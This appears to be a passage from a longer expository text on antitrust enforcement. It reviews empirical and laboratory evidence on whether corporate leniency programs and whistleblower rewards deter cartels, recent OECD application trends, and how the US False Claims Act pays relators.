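Discoveries jump at first because the authority is finding more of a large stock of existing cartels, then decline as that stock shrinks. If the program has no effect on new cartels, discoveries return to ten a year, since every cartel that forms is eventually found. They settle below ten only if fewer cartels are forming. An immediate rise followed by a fall below the old level is therefore a sign of deterrence as well as better detection. If some cartels break up on their own, the fall is even stronger evidence of deterrence, because better detection alone would leave discoveries permanently higher than before.

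Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, developed a model of this kind and tested it on all US indictments and information reports (the documents prosecutors use to bring criminal charges) from 1985 to 2005. Cartel discoveries rose sharply after the 1993 reform and then declined. Miller concluded that the evidence was consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

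One weakness of this inference is that discoveries would also fall if the authority became worse at finding cartels, perhaps because leniency applicants were taking up its staff's time, as in Chang and Harrington's model of an overloaded authority. Miller's method also can't separate the effect of leniency from the effects of other changes around 1993, including any delayed effect of the new sentencing guidelines.

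Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, proposed looking at how long discovered cartels had lasted. In their model, market conditions vary from year to year, and a cartel collapses when cheating becomes too tempting. Let s be the chance that the authority convicts the cartel in a given year, and H the chance that conditions are calm enough for it to hold together. The cartel survives the year with probability (1 − s)H, so its average life is

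1 / (1 − (1 − s)H).

When s is 10 percent, a sturdy cartel (H of 95 percent) lasts 6.9 years on average, and a fragile one (H of 60 percent) lasts 2.2 years. If half of all cartels are of each type, the average discovered cartel has lasted about 4.5 years.

If a leniency program makes collusion slightly less attractive, the fragile cartels collapse immediately and the sturdy ones survive, so the cartels left to discover last an average of 6.9 years. An effective policy therefore raises the average life of discovered cartels in the short run.

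In the long run the policy also affects the sturdy cartels. If s rises to 15 percent and H falls to 93 percent, their average life falls to 4.8 years, still a little above the original average. If s rises to 20 percent and H falls to 90 percent, it falls to 3.6 years. So Harrington and Chang found that leniency could move the long-run average either way. But in every numerical version of the model they tried, leniency reduced the number of cartels and raised the average duration of discovered cartels in the short run.

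They also worked out when a count of discovered cartels is informative. If a policy changes only the size of fines, the authority still finds the same share of cartels, so a 20 percent drop in discoveries means a 20 percent drop in cartels. Leniency changes the share that the authority finds, so a change in the count alone doesn't show whether there are more or fewer cartels.

The duration test assumes that the least profitable cartels are also the shortest-lived. Harrington and Chang construct a case in which this assumption fails. Industries with little to gain from collusion might also have unusually steady markets, so their cartels would last a long time, and a tougher policy would eliminate these long-lived cartels first. Harrington and Chang think such cases are uncommon.

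### Conflicting results from Europe

Steffen Brenner applied these ideas to the EU in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009), using cases from 1990 to 2003. He found that cartels discovered after the program began in 1996 had not lasted longer than those discovered before, and that the number of discoveries did not rise immediately. By either measure, the program seemed to have done little to destabilize cartels.

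Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, reached a more favorable conclusion from 126 cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. Zhou estimated hazard models, which measure the chance that a cartel ends in a given period if it has survived until then. The duration of discovered cartels rose immediately after the 2002 reform, and Zhou describes the increase as large and statistically significant.

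The two studies disagree partly because they test different policies. Brenner examined a program that left the reward for confessing to the Commission's discretion, and Zhou examined the 2002 reform, which guaranteed it. Brenner's data end in 2003, too soon to judge that reform. If immunity has to be certain to work, both results could be right, and the EU would have repeated the American experience of a weak first program followed by a stronger one.

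The studies also define the short run differently. Brenner used the first three years of the program. Zhou argues that theory gives no reason to choose three years, and instead classifies cartels by when they started, using those that began before the reform to study its short-run effect and those that began afterwards to study its long-run effect. This is closer to Harrington and Chang's reasoning, but it left Zhou with only five EU cartels that had formed since the reform. Zhou therefore studied the long run in the United States, where 40 discovered cartels had formed after the 1993 revision.

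Borrell and colleagues report similar results from 182 cartel decisions by the Commission and the Spanish competition authority. Cartels that formed before leniency was introduced and ended afterward lasted longer than those that ended before its introduction. Cartels that formed under leniency were the shortest-lived of the three groups.

Simple averages could produce this pattern even if leniency had no effect. Suppose that equal numbers of two-year and ten-year cartels form every year, so the average cartel lasts six years. On any given date, there are five times as many ten-year cartels in progress, because each lasts five times as long. Cartels in progress when a new law takes effect therefore last 8.7 years on average. If researchers collect their data five years later, every cartel that has both formed and ended since the law took effect is a two-year cartel. The cartels that formed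 after the law therefore appear shorter-lived than those that straddled it, as they would if leniency worked.

Hazard models can correct for some of this because they compare cartels that have already survived equally long. But they can't make up for the missing data on cartels that formed after 2002 and were still hidden when Zhou's data ended. Zhou also acknowledges that the Commission may concentrate on cases brought to it by leniency applicants. This would make the discovered cartels unrepresentative in a new way, which hazard models don't correct.

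### Comparing countries

Dong, Massa and Zaldokas searched company accounts for the effects of cartels. Their study, first titled *Busted Now What*, appeared in 2019 as *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers*. It uses differences in when 63 countries passed leniency laws, most of them between 1993 and 2011.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose profit margins fall from 30 to 28 percent in a country that adopts leniency, and from 30 to 29.5 percent over the same years in countries that have not yet adopted it. The half-point fall in the other countries presumably reflects something that affected everyone, such as a weak world economy, so the estimated effect of leniency is the remaining fall of 1.5 percentage points. Because hidden cartels also raise profit margins, the comparison can pick up effects on cartels that no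 authority ever finds.

The study found that leniency laws led to more convictions and lower gross margins, as one would expect if collusion had become harder. Firms also responded by making more acquisitions. Two cement makers that can no longer fix prices safely, for example, can merge and set a single price legally, so customers may gain less than the fall in collusion suggests. Marx and Zhou proposed the same explanation in 2015 and found evidence that leniency increased mergers among former cartel members.

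The main threat to this design is that countries choose when to adopt leniency. Borrell and colleagues found that richer countries with more effective antitrust policies adopted it earlier. If a government strengthens its competition authority and introduces leniency in the same year, the comparison attributes the effects of both changes to leniency. After correcting for self-selection, the same researchers found that leniency improved business people's opinion of their country's antitrust policy by 10 to 21 percent, especially where enforcement had been least credible. That is encouraging, but a better opinion of the policy doesn't establish that executives are less likely to fix prices.

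The studies by Miller, Zhou, Borrell and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues have different flaws, but all support the view that a credible promise of immunity makes collusion harder. Dong and colleagues' result is particularly helpful because it doesn't rely on how long discovered cartels lasted. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Do firms really race?

Officials like to describe leniency as a race. In 2001, Scott Hammond of the Department of Justice described a "winner-take-all" approach in which the second firm to report faces full prosecution. Similarly, in most theoretical models, firms either report as soon as a cartel breaks down or never report.

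Gärtner and Zhou studied 96 cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1996 and 2012. In 78 of them, at least one firm applied for leniency. They measured how long the first applicant in each of these cartels waited, counting from when the cartel ended or when leniency became available, whichever came later. More than three quarters of first applicants came forward after the cartel had ended, and nearly 40 percent waited at least a year. More than half applied after the Commission had launched dawn raids (surprise inspections of company offices).

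A later study, *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou 2016), counted every EU application up to 2014, including those from firms seeking second place or lower in the leniency queue. Of the 338 applications, 184 came after an investigation had opened. Applications within the same cartel arrived 32 weeks apart on average. For the United States, Zhou cites an estimate by Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall that 80 to 90 percent of applications came after the Department of Justice had started investigating.

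Second and third firms can be expected to apply late, because a discount is worth having only once another firm has confessed or investigators have arrived. The delays among first applicants are harder to explain, and they appear to conflict with the finding that an application preceded the investigation in 60 of 89 EU cases. Differences in the periods studied and in counting methods may explain some of the discrepancy. The Commission often covers several markets in one decision, which Borrell and colleagues count as one case and Zhou counts as several cartels. The 2002 reform also matters. Zhou found that the Commission had received an application before investigating in only 24 percent of the cartels it detected under the old rules, and that this share nearly tripled after the reform.

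The reform also seems to have shortened the delay before firms applied for leniency. In Gärtner and Zhou's data, the average fell from 20 months to nine, including cartels in which nobody applied before the investigation closed. Delays were also shorter in recessions.

These findings weaken the claim that authorities learn about most cartels through a sudden rush to confess. They do less damage to the idea that fear of betrayal ends cartels. Two cement makers might stop meeting because each thinks the other could report, then wait two years to see whether anyone investigates. In the data, this would look like a cartel that collapsed first and confessed later. Gärtner and Zhou also suggest that authorities have reason to exaggerate the rush to confess, since firms that believe in it are more likely to join it.

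Zhou found that a dawn raid did not raise the rate of leniency applications in the market under investigation, but did raise it in other markets where one of the same firms was colluding. Among cartels with overlapping members, 78 of 176 applications came within six months of a raid in a different market. After a raid on one division, a firm has good reason to check what its other divisions have been doing, and so do its partners in those other markets.

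### The cost of confessing

The cement makers' choices after their cartel has ended help explain why firms wait. They no longer have collusive profits to protect. Suppose there is still a 10 percent chance in total that the authority will find them out, and the fine is still $60 million. Staying silent costs each firm an expected $6 million and reporting first costs nothing, so both should report immediately.

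This leaves out the damages that a firm with immunity still owes its customers. A confession makes their lawsuits much easier to win, and US law allows them to claim three times their losses. If each cement maker overcharged its customers by $7 million, it owes $21 million once the cartel comes to light. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are now:

| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
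| Firm stays silent | −8.1 | −81 |
| Firm reports | −21 | −51 |

The first figure is a 10 percent chance of paying $81 million in fines and damages. If both firms report, each has an even chance of immunity but pays the damages either way. Silence is now cheaper as long as a firm thinks its rival is less than about 30 percent likely to report. But if an investigation raises the chance of conviction above 26 percent, each firm should report no matter what the other does. This produces the pattern in the data, where firms stay silent for a long time, then confess when investigators approach.

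The US Congress tried to reduce this obstacle with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004. A firm with immunity that helps its customers with their lawsuits pays them only for their actual losses and does not have to cover its partners' share. In the example, reporting first would then cost $7 million, less than the $8.1 million expected cost of silence, and both firms would again do best to report. But the margin is narrow, and the firm must trust that a court will later decide it helped the customers enough.

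Private damages can't explain most of the European delays that Gärtner and Zhou measured. European customers rarely sued cartels at the time, and the study leaves out applications after April 2008, when the Commission published proposals to help victims claim compensation. But any other cost of confessing has the same effect in the table as private damages. Under the 1996 rules, a firm could confess and still owe part of its fine. Members of worldwide cartels also had to consider American lawsuits. The shorter delays after 2002 fit this explanation, because the reform removed the uncertainty about the fine.

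European law has since made damages claims easier. A 2014 directive gives victims a right to full compensation, but it also protects leniency applicants by keeping their confessions out of court files and generally making an immune firm liable only to its own customers and suppliers. When leniency applications began to fall, the question of whether this protection was sufficient became pressing.

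### The decline in applications and the partial recovery

Leniency applications in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They then recovered. *OECD Competition Trends 2025* reports 383 applications in 2023 across a wider group of 69 jurisdictions, the most since 2016.

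The newest figures, in the OECD's *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, extend to 2024, when leniency applications fell again, by 20 percent. Chaining together the report's yearly growth rates gives the following figures, with 2015 set to 100. Those for applications and dawn raids exclude the United States.

| Year | Leniency applications | Dawn raids in cartel cases | New cartel investigations |
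|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 | 98 | 114 |
| 2017 | 75 | 111 | 109 |
| 2018 | 78 | 113 | 95 |
| 2019 | 67 | 117 | 92 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 | 73 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 | 66 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 | 73 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 | 70 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 | 84 |

The pandemic explains the plunge in 2020, because inspectors could not visit offices and firms that did not expect a raid had less reason to confess. But there had already been a fall of about a third over the previous four years, even as more countries were introducing leniency programs.

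The table gives limited support to the suspicion that applications fell because authorities had come to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves. Spagnolo had observed years earlier that self-reporting had replaced buyers' complaints, audits and dawn raids as the normal way to start a case. Immunity is valuable only to a firm that fears discovery, so neglecting other methods would eventually reduce applications too. New investigations did decline between 2016 and 2019, but dawn raids increased while applications were falling. Raids are an imperfect measure of independent detection, since some must have followed tips from leniency applicants, but the increase hardly suggests that authorities had stopped looking.

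Private damages fit the slow decline in applications before 2020 better. The OECD lists them among the likely causes, and A&O Shearman reports a widespread sense that follow-on lawsuits, together with liability in other countries, have reduced the number of applicants. The timing also fits, since EU governments were writing the damages directive into national law during those years. But applications almost doubled between 2021 and 2023, even though the threat of damages claims had not eased. A recovery that large would be surprising if damages had permanently made applying unattractive for most firms.

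The most hopeful explanation is that there are fewer cartels to report. Some of the largest fines on record, including €2.93 billion for a cartel of European truck makers, date from 2016 to 2018 and may have deterred other firms. A program should also receive fewer applications once it has exposed the cartels that existed when it began, as in the example of a shrinking stock. The recovery again counts against this explanation, because a lasting drop in the number of cartels would not normally be followed by a 58 percent rise in applications in one year, unless firms had postponed their confessions during the pandemic.

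Yearly totals are also volatile because they count applications instead of cartels. Zhou's sample of 127 cartels produced 338 applications, an average of between two and three each, and one large cartel can produce many more. A few big cases could therefore account for much of the rise in 2023 or the fall in 2024.

No single explanation fits the whole decade. Damages probably contributed to the early decline and the pandemic clearly deepened it, but there is no proof that cartels have become less common. The duration of newly discovered cartels might help settle the question, but EU investigations take almost four years on average, so many cartels that firms reported in 2023 will not appear in published decisions for some time.

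More recent signs are mixed. The Commission's director for cartels called the volume of applications "healthy", and the authorities in Canada and Singapore have reported increases, according to A&O Shearman. The firm counted 26 decisions in leniency cases in 2025, up from 21 the year before. In one of them, involving a car battery cartel, immunity reportedly saved the first applicant $1.13 billion. A company facing a fine of that size may gain from applying for leniency even if it then has to pay substantial damages.

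## Laboratory tests of leniency and rewards

Economists who study real cartels see only detected ones. In a laboratory, they can create the market and record every cartel, including those that nobody reports. They can also change one rule at a time, such as introducing immunity without changing the fine, whereas the US reform of 1993 came soon after fines had risen. They can also test policies that few governments have adopted, such as paying a cartel member to confess.

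### A price-fixing game for two

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2007 experiment in which 390 people in Stockholm and Rome played the part of firms. The computer paired each player with an anonymous rival, and in every round both chose a price from 0 to 12. A printed table showed how many points each combination of prices would earn. Each player earned 100 points if both charged 3, the price that competition should produce, and 180 if both charged 9. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the player with the lower price earned 296 points and the other earned 20.

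A round went as follows:

1. Each player had 15 seconds to say whether they wanted to discuss prices. If both said yes, they had formed a cartel.
2. For 30 seconds they exchanged the lowest prices they would accept. This produced an agreed price, which neither had to honor.
3. Each chose a price.
4. Each could report the cartel secretly, before seeing what the other had charged.
5. The screen revealed both prices. If nobody had reported yet, each had another chance to do so.
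6. If there was still no report, the computer detected the cartel with a probability of 10 percent.

A cartel could be punished until someone reported it or the computer detected it, even if its members never spoke again. After each round there was a 15 percent chance that the computer would reshuffle all the pairs and cancel any remaining liability. From round 20 onward, there was instead a 15 percent chance that the session would end. Players had a reason to care about future rounds because they never knew which round with a partner would be their last.

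Each person played under only one set of rules. In the version without antitrust law, talking carried no penalty and there was nothing to report. With fines only, each convicted member paid 200 points, even one who had reported. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported secretly, each paid 100. In the reward version, a player who reported alone also received the 200 points the partner paid.

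The cement makers' stability condition predicts when players should have stayed loyal. Colluding at a price of 9 brought an extra 80 points a round, less an expected fine of 20, and the pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together after each round. If they resumed colluding after any conviction, loyalty was worth 60 / 0.15 = 400 points. Undercutting and reporting was worth 196 with immunity and 396 with the reward, so two players who trusted each other should have ignored the offer of immunity and, narrowly, the reward too. If they expected a conviction to end their collusion for good, loyalty was worth about 255, more than reporting with immunity but less than reporting with the reward.

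### What the players did

| | No antitrust law | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per round that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of the time that pairs had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a member reported an existing cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
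| Average price outside cartels | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines more than halved the rate at which cartels formed, and leniency nearly halved it again. Immunity should not have deterred pairs who trusted each other, so the second drop suggests that many players did not trust their partners. They had good reason not to, since 70 percent of those who undercut their partner under leniency also secretly reported the cartel.

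*Trust and Deterrence*, a later experiment by the same team, studied this fear directly by varying the fine and the chance of detection. When immunity was available, the size of the fine mattered most, and a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them on its own. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most.

The example of the cement makers shows how a fine can deter a cartel even if the authority never investigates and only a confession can expose it. With a fine of $60 million, a firm should report only if it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that its partner will. With a fine of $600 million, the threshold falls to 23 percent, so a much smaller doubt about its partner is enough to justify reporting.

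Rewards had the largest effect on reporting. In the reward version, 120 cartels formed, and a member reported 118 of them in the cartel's first round. Only one pair chose not to report and colluded for the seven rounds they had left. No pair took turns reporting and collecting the money, which is how critics expect conspirators to exploit rewards.

Many players instead used the cartel as a trap. They agreed on a high price, undercut it and claimed the reward. This explains why players tried to form cartels more often than under leniency alone. Players kept accepting invitations to collude, many presumably hoping to claim the reward themselves, although Aubert and colleagues had argued that such traps would make firms wary of any invitation. Pairs formed cartels that kept to a high price for at least one round in 1.7 percent of the rounds in which they could have, compared with 5.3 percent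 under leniency alone.

The reward was also the only policy that lowered prices compared with having no antitrust law. Bigoni and colleagues describe the result as competitive pricing, which slightly overstates it, since the average price was 4.0 and full competition would have produced 3.

They also tried excluding the cartel's instigator from leniency. This did not change the number of cartels, but it raised prices. They warn against reading much into the result, because a cartel of two is the worst case for such a rule.

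### Why fewer cartels did not mean lower prices

Customers paid more under fines than with no law at all, and leniency only brought the average price back to where it started. The arithmetic for leniency is:

(0.264 × 7.02) + (0.736 × 4.06) ≈ 4.8.

Only about a quarter of pairs had a cartel at any time, but those cartels charged high prices. Without a law, almost every pair had a cartel, but most of these cartels worked badly.

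One reason is that, without a law, players who plan to cheat by undercutting risk nothing by agreeing to a high price first. In the first round of a new cartel, 27 percent of players charged 4 or less without a law, compared with about 16 percent under fines or leniency. But the remaining players also charged more when there was a law, so the smaller share of cheats cannot be the whole explanation.

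Under fines only, players could punish a partner who undercut them by reporting the cartel. Victims did so 29 percent of the time, even though they also lost 200 points. To test whether this threat kept prices up, Bigoni and colleagues ran a version in Rome without the option to report, and the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. They then gave players a new partner every round, so that punishing a cheat could bring no future benefit. Victims still reported 32 percent of the time, which suggests that they acted more from anger than calculation. In Spagnolo's theory, conspirators need leniency to make such a threat credible, but here the players' willingness to hurt themselves made it credible without leniency.

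That cannot explain the high prices under leniency, because cheats had usually reported before their victims could. Under leniency, the deterrent was that players whose partner had betrayed them almost never tried to collude again, whereas about 40 percent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately under fines only. A player who undercut after at least one round of successful collusion went on to earn an average of 119 points a round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines only. Anyone who had found a reliable partner under leniency therefore had a lot to lose by cheating.

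The figure of 7.0 for cartel prices under leniency is also partly an artifact of how the experiment counts cartels. A secret report ends the cartel, so the price war that follows counts as competition. Under fines, the cartel legally continues during the price war, which lowers its average price. In the first round in which a pair talked, when this difference in counting matters much less, cartel prices averaged 7.0 under fines, 6.7 under leniency and 5.9 without a law. Cartels that formed despite a law fairly clearly charged more, but it is not clear that leniency raised their prices further.

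Bigoni and colleagues warn that field evidence of fewer cartels, such as Miller's finding that the 1993 reform probably reduced their number, does not establish that customers paid less. Dong and colleagues' finding that profit margins fell after countries adopted leniency is more reassuring on this point, since margins reflect the cartels that survive as well as those that disappear.

### Other games, other prices

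Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007), in *Blowing the Whistle*, had earlier tested leniency in a market with three firms that met only once. Compared with ordinary fines, leniency reduced the number of cartels, but paying the reporter a bonus increased it, apparently because players were setting the same traps as in Stockholm and Rome. A single round is a poor test of loyalty, however, because a player who betrays the others has no future cooperation to lose.

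*Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) describes an experiment in Amsterdam in which 156 students played as firms in 52 groups of three. Each group stayed together for at least 20 rounds. Prices ran from 101 to 110, and the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. A cartel could form only if all three firms agreed to talk. Under leniency, the first firm to report paid no fine and the second paid half.

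| | Talking is free | Fines only | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Rounds with a price above the competitive level | 60% | 50% | 16% |

In the Amsterdam experiment, leniency reduced prices as well as the number of cartels. The cartels that still formed agreed on prices as high as in the other versions, but at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of them, compared with 75 percent under fines only. The authority caught the other 3 percent, and no cartel under leniency lasted more than one round.

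Requiring everyone in a group to agree before they could talk seems to have helped limit collusion. About as many students wanted to talk under leniency as under fines, but more groups had a lone member who refused. Around 10 percent of students in the leniency version never agreed to talk in any round, and each of them kept their whole group from talking. The difference from the fines-only version is too small to rule out chance, but the mechanism is plausible, because a conspiracy that needs everyone's consent is harder to start when it involves more people.

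The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't be sure why cartels that survived leniency charged more in one and less in the other. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that reshuffling the players made the difference. The Amsterdam students kept the same two partners throughout, so an early betrayal could damage trust for the rest of the session. In Stockholm and Rome, players who had learned that betrayal leads to a price war could start again with someone else and keep to the agreement. Amsterdam is closer to real life in this respect, because a cement maker, for example, can't easily change its rivals.

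The Amsterdam fines were also unusual in that they were 10 percent of a firm's revenue in that round, so victims who had sold nothing paid no fine and could report a cheat for one point. A student who undercut an agreed price of 107 by charging 106 made 6 points, but lost 4.6 overall if a partner reported and the student had not. Theory therefore predicts that every successful cheat should report, but only 51 percent did.

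Both experiments restricted conversation to an exchange of numbers, but real conspirators can explain themselves, threaten and apologize. Apesteguia and colleagues came closer to real conversation by allowing ten minutes of discussion. An experiment by Cooper and Kühn, which Bigoni and colleagues cite, found that free conversation can make collusion more stable. Players could explain how they would punish cheating, and a scolding often worked as well as a price war at much less cost. Experiments that restrict conversation may therefore exaggerate how easily suspicion breaks up a conspiracy.

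Experiments on bribery also cast doubt on how well leniency and rewards work against long relationships. Abbink and Wu offered players amnesty and rewards for reporting a corrupt deal between a firm and an official. The offers strongly deterred one-off deals but had only a limited effect when the same two players dealt with each other repeatedly, according to the summary in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020).

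### When payment offends

A reward might discourage someone who would have reported without one. An employee who sees reporting as a duty may not want to look or feel like someone who betrayed a colleague for money. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces the moral motive. Cartel experiments are poorly suited to detecting it, since their participants play the role of competing firms and have little moral reason to report.

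Butler and colleagues designed a game set in a company. A manager could break the law, which benefited the manager and the employees at the expense of six other players, who represented the public. An employee could report the manager and trigger a penalty. Reporting cost the employee money in some versions, while in others a reward more than covered the cost. In some versions, members of the public could also send a smiling or frowning face to an employee who had reported.

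Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially crowd out non-monetary motives. The prospect of public judgment encouraged employees to report when the public was aware of the harm, and discouraged them when it was not. An earlier experiment by Schmolke and Utikal also found that even modest payments made people more likely to report.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, worked with the Afghan education ministry to telephone 2,040 employees at 151 schools and ask in confidence which colleagues had been absent. He offered some employees money for each reported absence. He also told some that the ministry might see the reports and punish the absentees, and promised the others that it would not. The table gives the share of employees who reported at least one recent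 absence.

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might face punishment | 15% | 10% |
| Colleagues would not face punishment | 6% | 12% |

Payment almost doubled reporting when a report could not harm anyone, so the sums were large enough to matter. The employees were generally willing to take money for information, but they objected to taking it for hurting a colleague. In interviews some months later, 58 percent approved of unpaid reporting, but 69 percent had reservations about paid reporting. Payment backfired only in schools where most of the staff opposed it.

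This result conflicts less with the company experiment than it appears to. The employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment were reporting a stranger who had managed them for an hour, while many of the Afghan teachers lived in small communities and worked beside their colleagues every day. Absence from work is also a milder offence than most fraud. Payment seems most likely to backfire when informants feel close to the people the report would hurt and doubt that they deserve it.

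Fiorin's unpaid employees reported more than twice as often when their reports could have consequences, apparently because they wanted something to happen. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study of misconduct in organizations, supports this. Misconduct spread quickly when people had no reporting channel or did not use the one they had. When punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report and misconduct fell substantially.

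### How far the results carry over

In the Stockholm and Rome experiment, a fine of 200 points, worth one euro, cut the formation of cartels by more than half. Players took home about €25 for two hours. In theory the absolute amounts matter less than their ratio, and the fine was 2.5 times the extra profit that each member of a perfect cartel earned in a round. But some behavior surely depends on the stakes. A student may give up a euro to punish a cheat, but a cement maker would be very unlikely to pay $40 million to do so. Bigoni and colleagues expect such costly revenge to matter little in real cartels. They think that leniency's effect on cartel formation and the effect of rewards on prices are more likely to hold outside the laboratory.

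Leniency probably looks more effective in the lab than it is, because the players were anonymous. They could not see or befriend each other, so they could betray each other without social consequences. The executives Leslie describes had spent years building the trust that these players lacked.

Practice has a similar effect. Under leniency, about 60 percent of players who undercut their partner also reported secretly in the first five rounds, and more than 90 percent did in the last five. They learned to use immunity by trying it repeatedly. A sales manager who joins only one cartel in a career is more like a player in the early rounds, although the company's lawyers may make up for some of the inexperience.

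Results also varied between the two cities. In Rome, 71 percent of players tried to form a cartel in their first round with a new partner under fines only, compared with 22 percent under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66 and 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Spagnolo and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of the paper that culture may affect which policy works best. Each city had few sessions, so the contrast might also reflect who happened to take part. Under either explanation, the results are better evidence that leniency reduces attempts to form cartels than of how much it reduces them.

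The worst that a betrayed player in these experiments could do was charge a low price or report the cartel, and a reshuffle ended the relationship. A member of a criminal gang who considers informing, by contrast, may be weighing a reduced sentence against the risk of being killed. Experiments with small sums of money give almost no guidance on how large an offer would have to be to overcome that fear, or whether any offer could do so without physical protection.

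## Paying insiders: the False Claims Act, the SEC program and antitrust rewards

Immunity does not help the accountant who found the secret sales reports at one of the cement firms, but American law may offer her money in three ways. If the firms sold cement for a federal dam at the cartel's price, after certifying that they had set their bids independently, she can sue them for fraud under the False Claims Act. If her employer's shares trade on a stock exchange and it misled investors about the source of its profits, she can report it to the SEC. Since 2025, she has also been able to report the cartel itself to the Department of Justice and seek a share of the criminal fine. To compare the three, suppose each would lead her employer to pay $40 million.

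### From sealed complaint to payment

The accountant's lawyer files a complaint in the government's name. Under the U.S. Code, the complaint stays secret, or under seal, for at least 60 days, even from her employer, and she must give the government substantially all the important evidence she has. The secrecy and the evidence allow investigators to check her story before the firm can prepare a defence. Judges can extend the seal, and some cases stay secret for years.

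The act's first-to-file rule, which bars copycat suits, resembles the first-reporter rule in a leniency program. If a colleague files a day earlier, the accountant's suit fails even if her evidence is better. She has less to fear from filing second than a cement maker does from reporting second, because she misses out on a reward while the firm faces a fine. She also can't base a suit on allegations that are already public, unless she took them to the government first or has independent knowledge that adds something important.

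If the government then takes over the case, the Justice Department runs it and can settle or dismiss it over the accountant's objections, after a court hearing. If the government declines, she can continue alone. Either way, the firm has good reason to settle, because the act makes it liable for three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for every false claim. If the firm overcharged the dam project by $20 million, it could owe more than $60 million, so a $40 million settlement is plausible.

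| How the case proceeds | Relator's share | Payment on $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes over | 15–25% | $6–10 million |
| The government takes over, but the case rests mainly on public information | Up to 10% | Up to $4 million |
| The government declines and the relator wins or settles | 25–30% | $10–12 million |

Within each range, the share depends largely on how much the relator contributed. The firm also has to pay her reasonable legal costs.

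Relators get a higher percentage when the government declines to join their suit, but usually of a much smaller sum. From October 1986 to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, suits that the government took over or otherwise pursued brought in $53.1 billion, and those it declined brought in $7.9 billion. The department has historically taken over about a quarter of the suits. If that share held throughout the period, the average suit it joined brought in about 20 times as much as the average suit it declined, partly because relators drop many declined cases. The accountant therefore has far more to gain from persuading the government to join than from the extra percentage points.

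### A record year for lawsuits

Relators filed 31 suits in fiscal 1987, just after Congress increased the rewards. They filed 980 in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, both records at the time.

Health care and defence, the act's traditional subjects, account for little of the recent growth in lawsuits. Between 2023 and 2025, relators' suits over health programs rose from 348 to 458, and defence suits stayed at about 40. Suits in all other fields rose from 324 to 798. This last group includes fraud involving tariffs and pandemic aid, which the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists as priorities. Some of the new relators are probably outsiders who search public data for suspicious patterns, so the growth does not necessarily mean that more insiders are coming forward.

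The government recovered $6.89 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, also a record, and $5.34 billion of it came from relators' suits. Relators received only $330 million, or 6.2 percent of the money from their suits, although their normal minimum is 15 percent. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* points to two large judgments on appeal, $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, from which nobody has yet been paid. Excluding them raises the share only to just under 10 percent. The Justice Department also notes that it calculates each share on the part of a recovery tied to the relator's own claims, and pays it as the money comes in.

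The totals since 1986 are a better guide to what relators can expect. They have received $9.96 billion of the $60.97 billion recovered in their cases, or about 16 percent. Their suits account for 71 percent of all recoveries under the act, so the government depends heavily on relators to find fraud, or at least to start the cases.

### The constitutional challenge

A reward attracts informants only if they expect the government to honor it, and opponents of the False Claims Act have been asking courts to declare its private lawsuits unconstitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in Florida, alleging that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, a federal health insurance program. The government declined to take over the case, and she litigated alone for several years. In 2024 a district judge dismissed it, reasoning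 that relators, the private plaintiffs under the Act, exercise so much federal authority that the Constitution requires the president to appoint them.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighboring states, reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. In the opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the judges reasoned that a federal officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's job lasts for one case, pays once and only if the case succeeds, and can't pass to a successor. They therefore held that relators are not officers and don't need a presidential appointment. That was enough to reverse, so they did not decide whether relators exercise significant federal authority.

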